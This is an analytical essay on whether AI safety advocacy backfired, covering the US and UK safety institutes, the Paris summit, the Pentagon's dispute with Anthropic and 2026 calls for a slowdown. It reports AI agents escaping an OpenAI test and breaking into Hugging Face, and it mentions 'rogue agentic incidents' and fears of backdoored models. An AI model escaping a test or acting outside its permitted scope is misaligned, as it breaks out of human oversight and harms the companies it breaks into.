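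The most important complication is that advocacy may bring forward a race programme that was nearly certain to happen. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of starting one each year without advocacy and a 40% chance with it. After two years, the chance that the programme has begun is 36% without advocacy and 64% with it, so about 44% of programmes begun with advocacy would not have begun by then without it. After ten years, the chances are 89% and 99%, and that share falls to about 10%. Advocacy halves the average time before the programme begins, from five years to two and a half, but an observer who looked only at the ten-year outcome would conclude that the advocates hardly mattered.

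The AI safety community values delay as time to learn how to control the systems, so by its own reasoning losing two and a half years is a serious harm, though it would be a minor one for most technologies. By the same reasoning, engagement did substantial good if it held back a race for a while, even if the race later went ahead. To settle which happened, researchers would need records of when a minister or general first asked for the money and which drafts they had in front of them at the time.

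## 2025 to mid-2026: Which government institutions lasted, and whom they served

Defenders of early engagement usually point to the bodies that Britain and the United States set up around the Bletchley summit to test advanced AI models as its useful legacy. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) reviewed two years of advocacy and found mostly failure. California's safety bill had failed, and its opponents had learned to work together. Biden's executive order was in danger. Briefings had left some officials with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and advocates lost credibility when the evidence suggested a smaller risk. Leicht thought the safety institutes were the big exception, because they had gathered expertise with little political damage and would have influence once the dangers became concrete.

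Both institutes still existed in November 2026, under new names. Whether they kept their purpose is a separate question, and so is whether governments would have set them up without the AI safety community.

### How the American institute began

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025. He was roughly its fifth employee, and Stanford lent him to the government free of charge. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), started on the same day. In a March 2025 talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), Reich said that the Commerce Department paid for the institute with "couch change" because Congress had never authorised or funded it.

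The institute's main job was to run tests under a voluntary agreement the White House reached with the leading companies in 2023. The companies let government staff examine new models before release. The staff mostly checked whether a model could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it showed signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Reich doubted that the agreement had been hard to negotiate, because it suited the companies. They could say that they were not the ones judging their own models, and outside tests might help protect them from liability after a disaster.

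In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes with ten government members. Reich had feared that the new administration would cut or compromise the US institute. By March 2025 its director and a few others had left, but as far as he knew, most of the staff had stayed and no company had withdrawn.

### The Paris summit

The diplomacy that had begun at Bletchley fared worse. The Bletchley meeting had sought cooperation between governments, a firmer science of extreme risks, and a place for companies to present their safety plans. An interim meeting in Seoul in May 2024 continued this work. The next full summit was in Paris in February 2025. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who denies that China was racing to AGI, attended it and described it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank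 RUSI.

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and focused mostly on investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. Researchers and companies who wanted to present security threats or safety plans had to organise their own events in hotels around Paris. The organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, which had come out of Bletchley, in a back room. The opening speaker called existential risk science fiction, but the summit gave little attention to present harms either.

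On the second day JD Vance, now vice president, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes his best-known line, that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. According to a Times report that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, the Americans had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations, then refused to sign it anyway.

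Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the AI safety community came to Paris expecting governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley, even if their priorities had shifted. "They were wrong," he added, and he counted himself among those who had underestimated how fast politics was changing. Because he took part and wanted the process to succeed, his account is good evidence that the summits had created much less lasting commitment than advocates believed. He advised the community not to try to win back the next summit and to set up separate channels for the most serious security risks. India, the next host, called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

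The larger complaint in Vance's speech was about foreign governments that regulate American companies, and the administration would have had that complaint without a safety movement. The speech still looks like backlash, since Vance was plainly answering people who warned about AI, and he mocked a phrase of theirs. But there is little sign that the advocates' work led to his policy.

### New names and new mandates

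On 14 February 2025, days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

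Politico headlined its story "Britain dances to JD Vance's tune". UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed by what it saw as the government's turn from safety to national security. Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

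The AI safety community cared most about whether the institute would still study models that escape human control. Kyle (2025), writing to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, explained the new name with the same list of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes. But a statement to Parliament that day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), also warned of risks "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broad enough to include loss of control. Reich thought the change was only branding, and Britain's later record mostly supports him.

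The announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI models in public services. The government was considering Anthropic as a supplier while its institute tested the company's products. This gave ministers a reason to prefer mild findings, though nobody has shown that the institute produced any.

The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The office would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The statement did not mention models that copy themselves, which Reich had named among the original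 concerns.

It also gave the office competitive duties. CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad, and help secure American dominance of international standards. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to promoting innovation, speed and competitiveness.

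MacKenzie was right about the staff's daily work, because the testing continued. Carvao was closer on what the government now wanted from them. It expected an office that safety advocates had welcomed to help American companies fight foreign rules, which resembles the *instrument* kind of backfire. But it would count as one only if the office did this better than the trade officials and diplomats who already did it, and the office had neither the money nor the staff for that.

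### Money, staff and access

Britain spent far more on its institute than the United States spent on CAISI. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the British institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes half of a two-year loan and puts it at about $15 million. On that basis, the British institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI. It also has more than three times as many staff.

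The British institute also moved closer to the centre of power. When the prime minister broke up the science department in July 2026, he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the institute took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, which AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects to growing alarm about cyberattacks and to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists a further £40 million for a unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents", in which AI systems act on their own in harmful ways.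 The advocates had worried about such incidents in 2023.

CAISI had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and the head of CAISI's parent agency filled in.

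CAISI's access to models nevertheless improved. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that in May CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers whose models it could test before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

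Laws are also a form of capacity, and officials cannot set them aside as easily as an office without legal powers. The EU's AI Act survived, including the rules for general-purpose models that safety advocates had pressed for, although Leicht thought the act as a whole had used up much goodwill. After an earlier bill failed, California adopted a narrower law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Trump administration tried to stop other states from following, and Platformer reported that it pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their bills.

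### What the tests of Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The British institute tested Mythos that month, and it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts. This result is more credible than a company's announcement because the testers had no product to sell, but a simulation doesn't show how the model would do against defenders who notice it and try to stop it.

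Platformer describes how the Trump administration changed course. Trump had cancelled Biden's testing requirements in his first week back in office. David Sacks had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained an atmosphere of fear. By early May 2026 the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Officials were also discussing a formal government review of new models before release. The New York Times reported that the review might resemble a process Britain was developing. In July Kratsios told a House committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

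Platformer attributes the change to what Mythos could do and does not mention the British test. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Nothing public shows that the British result changed a decision in Washington, where officials had their own reasons for alarm. The timing supports Leicht's argument that advocates had used up their political influence too early, since one capable model changed the administration's position more than years of warnings had. Still, once officials wanted models tested, they had an office with trained staff and working relationships with developers, which is roughly what Leicht had hoped the institutes would provide.

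The same discovery made the government want the model. The National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products. Other officials worked to widen federal access to it while the administration was trying to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" over a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Evidence that a model can break into networks is a reason for caution about releasing it, but it also makes the model attractive to agencies that break into networks. Anthropic's announcement probably attracted this interest before any institute reported, so the episode fits the *persuasion* kind of backfire only loosely.

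CAISI lost influence just as the administration became more interested in AI testing. In June the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security officials to have more say over testing. CAISI continued to test models internally. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers, while Sacks warned that excessive testing by anyone would slow the industry.

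Transformer then examined how the administration came to restrict Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, through export controls. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. But the tests appear to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This unflattering account of CAISI is more believable because Transformer's main funder might be expected to want the institutes to look influential.

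The British institute's clearest influence was on the companies. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none from CAISI. Transformer also says the institute's work feeds into British regulation and that it cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, but gives no example of a minister who reversed a decision because of a test. In October, WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the institute was evaluating the newest models after working with developers and the American government.

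Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that by November the American office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some hoped this would bring the office more attention and money, while critics feared that officials would soften or bury its findings to please the industry. Some work still reached the public through a partner, Scale AI, which also sells AI to the Pentagon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the company's test of chemistry risks.

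### The charge that safety tests ease military use

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that the safety community's methods could make it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable systems. This is the fullest statement of the *cover* kind of backfire. They began with how engineers treat dangerous machinery. A society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a particular system stays below that threshold in a particular setting. For example, Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also grade protective equipment by how often it fails when needed, from up to one failure in 10 uses for the lowest grade to no more than one in 10,000 for the highest.

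No government has agreed on thresholds like these for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argued that AI companies and safety organisations had filled the gap with their own tests while borrowing the engineers' vocabulary, a practice they call "safety revisionism". A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers have used the term for claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be. A military official who sees the familiar term may assume that the model has met the familiar standard, and approve it. Talk of an arms race with China adds pressure to approve it quickly.

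They also thought Vance could dismiss safety in his Paris speech, and almost immediately praise "reliable power plants", because AI researchers had detached the word "safety" from its ordinary meaning and tied it to speculative dangers. In the ordinary sense, safety includes making power plants reliable, which is a large part of what safety engineers do.

Khlaaf and Myers West gave two serious military examples. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was meant to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, but it examined broad capabilities instead of applying established military tests, and its work led to a unit for rapid experiments. The two researchers wrote that the British institute had taken an approach similar to the task force's. In Gaza, the Israeli army used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations when choosing targets, despite evidence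 that the models handled Arabic poorly.

The comparison with the British institute is the weak point, because the institutes test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Neither institute's published mandate includes approving a targeting system. Reich said the American staff were "always at pains" to explain that they did not certify models as safe. Khlaaf and Myers West name no official who approved a military system because a safety institute had tested it. They do not connect the Israeli army's choices to either institute, and Task Force Lima belonged to the Pentagon. Much of their evidence concerns companies' frameworks, and some of those companies want to sell to armed forces.

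Reich did worry that people would treat the tests as safety certification, a concern close to AI Now's. Both institutes have partners in defence, and some American testing now takes place in classified settings. If CAISI's reports stay private, outsiders cannot check whether officials are using a finding about chemical weapons as evidence of safety in other areas. To prove the charge, someone would need an approval file showing that officials used an institute's results in place of the military's own trials.

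### Would the institutes exist without the advocates?

People from the AI safety community or close to it helped build both institutes. Reich names Ben Buchanan, who had come to the White House from CSET, as a chief architect of Biden's order on AI. Leung had co-written a 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced models before she became the British institute's chief technology officer. Congress had not asked for the American institute and did not fund it when it opened, so the institute depended on a few people inside the administration who wanted it.

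Governments would probably have started testing models by 2026 even without the advocates, because others had reasons to want testing too. Testing gave the companies protection, and OpenAI was still lobbying for the American office under a president who had no obligation to the advocates. Within weeks of Mythos, the Trump administration was considering a formal review of new models before release, an idea its own officials had once mocked.

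Without the advocates, that testing would probably have started later and been run by the security agencies from the start. The Wall Street Journal's analysts expected those agencies to share much less with the public than a civilian office had. On this view, the advocates got testing started about two and a half years earlier and placed it in a civilian office. In the United States, that office has already lost much of its public role. The head start mattered more in Britain, where the institute had the staff to test Mythos in the month it appeared. A body founded in response to Mythos could not have done so.

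## Early 2026: The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from the federal government and from every company that does business with the military, after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for two purposes. Anthropic had long had close ties to the AI safety community, and within days critics argued that the community's warnings had made the Pentagon want to control AI.

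### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. The Pentagon did not consider these limits a security risk at the time, and while they were in force one of its agencies gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

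The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the department to include similar language in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

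Amodei defended these restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance mainly because the law had not caught up with AI. *The future we feared is already here* (2026), an Ezra Klein column reprinted in the Oman Observer, reports that the talks collapsed over a clause barring the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse bulk commercial data. The government can acquire such data legally, so analysing it might not count as surveillance. Amodei argued that AI could combine scattered, harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life.

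The Pentagon held that an elected government, not a supplier, decides how the military uses what it buys. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them.

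Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan, said in an interview that people in the room had told him this "did not happen", according to a reader's summary posted under one of Ball's essays. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

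On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

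### The designation and OpenAI's contract

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies that depended on them, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Nvidia from dealing with Anthropic.

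The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, excluding it only from purchases for national security systems. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had signed the memo justifying the designation, which described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat.

OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and would protect them with contract language and technical safeguards. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". Klein was sceptical too, but thought the difference between the two cases might have more to do with trust than with wording. OpenAI's leaders were friendlier to the administration, and its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had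 given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee. Either the Pentagon had some reason for punishing Anthropic beyond the limits it wanted, or OpenAI's assurances were weaker than the company claimed.

### The rulings so far

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them in public, and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

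The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the second law and refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

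On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought its motives made no difference, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not apply to a contractor who enforces restrictions honestly and openly.

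The two decisions can stand together because the laws define the risk differently. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may buy Claude and contractors may use it elsewhere. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case and that the administration opposed this on 18 November. On 20 November, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

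### Mock's Happy Meal and Marcus's own goal

On 2 March, before the formal notice arrived, Casey Mock published *Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal* in his newsletter, Tomorrow's Mess. He asked readers to imagine a six-year-old who has seen endless McDonald's commercials and is then driven past a McDonald's. In his analogy, Hegseth was the child and the AI safety community had made the commercials. The blog post *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) quotes much of the essay.

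Mock argued that rationalists and effective altruists had spent most of a decade calling AI the hinge of history and insisting that whoever controlled it would control the future. Policymakers and journalists largely accepted this, and so gave up the case for governing AI like an ordinary technology. In Mock's view, once impulsive officials with little respect for institutional limits came to power, they were bound to want control of AI for themselves. Mock thought the community failed to foresee this because it expected powerful people to act on a clear idea of their own interests and could not account for bad faith, whims and petty rivalries.

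Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about large language models, agreed, and regretted not having published a similar essay the previous summer. In his view, people who warned that AGI was near had wanted to slow AI down but had sped it up. He argued that they gave AI companies free publicity, which helped the companies get rich on a promise they had not kept, and helped convince the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he wrote that governments had become so "covetous" of the technology that they had "taken it by force". He also feared that armies would use unreliable systems in war, and that people would ignore the warnings when real AGI arrived.

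Both described backfire by *persuasion*, and the dispute gave that argument its first example of a named official who had tried to take control of a named company's technology.

### Where Pentagon leaders got their view of AI

The threat to use the Defense Production Act is the best evidence for Mock's view, because a government that sees AI as just another product has little reason to commandeer it. The threat was also the closest Washington had come to fulfilling Landau-Taylor's prediction that a persuaded government would take AI away from the companies, although Hegseth threatened to take the product, not the research.

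But Hegseth did not carry out that threat. He expelled Anthropic and turned to its competitors, so Marcus was wrong that the government had taken the technology by force. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had plenty of other vendors, which he is unlikely to have said if he believed that control of the best model would decide the future.

Hegseth also had a more direct source for his opinion of Claude than anyone's essays, because his department had been using the model. Anthropic said government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Klein writes that the military used it in the raid on Nicolás Maduro and in the war with Iran. Before the dispute became public, Hegseth had urged the whole force to adopt AI in a speech to generals at Quantico, described in 404 Media's *In Unhinged Speech, Pete Hegseth Says He's Tired of ‘Fat Troops’*. None of this shows who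 first convinced him that AI mattered. He knew of the community but spoke of it with contempt. His January memo promised an end to "utopian idealism", and when he announced the designation he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He could still have absorbed the claim from a movement he despised, but in the undisputed facts in Lin's order, no official justified the Pentagon's demands by saying that AI would decide the future.

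The reasons officials did give were ordinary. The demand for "any lawful use" applied to every AI supplier, which makes it a procurement policy. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, later raised an objection that could apply to vital military suppliers of any kind. It argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when such a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

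This explains why the Pentagon wanted the limits removed, but not why it went beyond cancelling the contract. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. Officials had praised the company for two years under the same limits, and nobody called it a supply chain risk until the argument reached the press. Political hostility to Anthropic had also been growing. Elon Musk, whose company xAI signed a deal in February to put its model on classified systems, had been attacking Anthropic online for months. Katie Miller, a former xAI employee married to Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, called Anthropic's politics "deeply leftist".

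Ball blamed the government's use of its power. He called Hegseth's announcement an attempt at "corporate murder" and thought that even if it failed, investors would learn that they must do business on the government's terms or lose their businesses. In his essay *Clawed*, published the same day as Mock's, he called the affair a "death rattle of the old republic" (quoted in Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*). Yet Ball thinks AI may change government as deeply as the printing press did, which is close to the belief that Mock blamed for the dispute. Ball drew the opposite conclusion from it, so the belief alone does not make people want the state to seize the technology, and how officials already think about power matters at least as much.

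The AI safety community's ideas are easier to find in the justification for the designation than in the motives behind it. Michael's memo described AI models as black boxes that might contain hidden biases or backdoors and might change their behaviour during an operation. AI safety researchers have raised similar concerns for years. Klein reports that Hegseth's defenders also worried that Claude might come to see the administration as unethical and try to obstruct it. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank asked the appeals court in November not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. That brief came eight months after the decision, so it cannot show what caused it, but it does show that officials and their allies can use safety warnings against the company that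 issued them. This harm is closer to *backlash* than to the one Mock described.

### Whether the claims were exaggerated

Mock wrote that the community's predictions had been wrong "nearly without exception", and Marcus listed failures from the summer of 2025. He said language models could not reliably count letters or follow the rules of chess. He knew of hardly any field in which they acted without human help, and he compared their coding to autocomplete.

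Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks later. The model completed simulated network attacks for the British institute, which is far beyond what autocomplete can do. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies. She notes that the government never explained why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

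The premise that AI's power was oversold therefore looks wrong now, at least for hacking. Marcus more narrowly disputed the forecast that AGI would arrive within two or three years, which cannot be settled until 2027 or 2028. Mythos also failed most of its attempts in the British test, which fits his complaint about reliability. The largest claim Mock attacked, that whoever controls AI will control the future, remains unproven even though a model can break into networks.

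Mock's causal argument could hold even if the community was right about AI, because an accurate claim that a technology is powerful can tempt an official as much as an exaggerated one. But in that case his implied remedy, that advocates should have spoken more modestly, would not have worked, because officials would still have noticed once the models began to find flaws in their software. Advocates could have delayed the Pentagon's interest but probably not prevented it.

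His criticism of how the community imagines officials also holds up, regardless of what AI can do. In little more than a week, the Pentagon praised Claude, threatened to commandeer it, banned Anthropic and reported that a contract was close. A strategy of giving good information to sensible officials offers no obvious way to deal with such reversals. But Lin did find a consistent motive behind the Pentagon's actions, and advocates didn't need a theory about AI to anticipate that an administration might punish public criticism.

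Marcus's claim about wealth depends more on the premise. If the models do valuable work, customers are paying for that work, not for predictions about AI. Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, so plenty of firms were relying on Claude. Marcus has a better case about the early years, when people worried about AI put money into DeepMind and OpenAI before either had much to sell. His fear that unreliable systems will be used in war does not depend on the premise. Amodei gave much the same reason for refusing to supply Claude for autonomous weapons.

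### What the two limits achieved

Defenders of the community can read the dispute in the opposite way. A company shaped by ideas about AI safety insisted on limits on surveillance and killing even though this greatly harmed the company, and Hegseth said no other vendor had asked for them. He had a reason to make Anthropic look isolated, but OpenAI publicly committed to the same limits only after Anthropic's refusal had made them a national issue. Without Anthropic, the Pentagon might have put "any lawful use" into every contract with little public debate.

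There is no evidence that the limits stopped any particular operation. They were promises in a contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used its model. Amodei said the company had never objected to a specific military operation. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. A critic could fairly argue that the company's reputation for caution made it easier for the military to adopt such models, and that the two limits helped Anthropic's staff accept the work.

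The limits may also have made it harder for other companies to set their own. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks, even if the supplier's motives are good. In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. They warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. One of the seventeen was Jake Sullivan, who had backed the 2022 chip controls. Saif Khan, who had helped to design those controls, joined Ball in a separate brief for Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Sullivan and Khan had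 both wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China in AI, but they did not think this meant the Pentagon should be free to punish a company for refusing its terms.

Klein thought Congress should decide how the government may use AI, because a contract binds only the company that signs it. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, told him that Congress had not done its job, partly because members were afraid of the political money behind AI. Without a law, when one company refuses, the Pentagon can buy from another, as it did in February.

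## Mid-2026 to now: Louder warnings and Washington's response

Most of the warnings in this dispute were about AI systems that did not yet exist. In the summer of 2026, officials heard new warnings while AI systems were breaking into real companies, and some of the people giving the warnings had built the systems. Washington's response was contradictory. In September, President Trump dismissed the danger and his officials attacked effective altruism by name, but the same month the White House agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and signed a safety accord with six companies.

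### The appeals for a slowdown

In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Sanger and Volz of the New York Times describe it as a deliberate echo of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. That was an awkward model, because Belfield had used Einstein's letter as an example of a warning that multiplied the danger. Unlike Einstein, the scientists of 2026 wanted the government to restrain a technology rather than build it first, but they had no more control than he did over how the government would respond.

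In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had worked for OpenAI, publicly resigned. He wrote that the two companies professed deep concern while speeding towards "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% risk of mass extinction over the next decade.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a global slowdown. He asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on pace, and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators even if other companies did not. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council later that month. In 2024 Amodei had wanted democracies to gain military superiority through AI,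 and any official who had taken that advice would be hard to persuade that rival governments should now hold back together.

Ben Buchanan, the former White House official whom some credit with the 2022 chip controls, told Sanger and Volz that the world could respond to exponential progress only "too early or too late". He thought it had missed its chance to be too early.

### Trump's refusal and the attack on effective altruism

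Two days before Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He said he had none, but he worried that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win. He accepted that AI was powerful but not that it was dangerous, the combination Landau-Taylor's argument requires. However, Trump had been talking about winning since his first days back in office, and many people besides the advocates had encouraged him.

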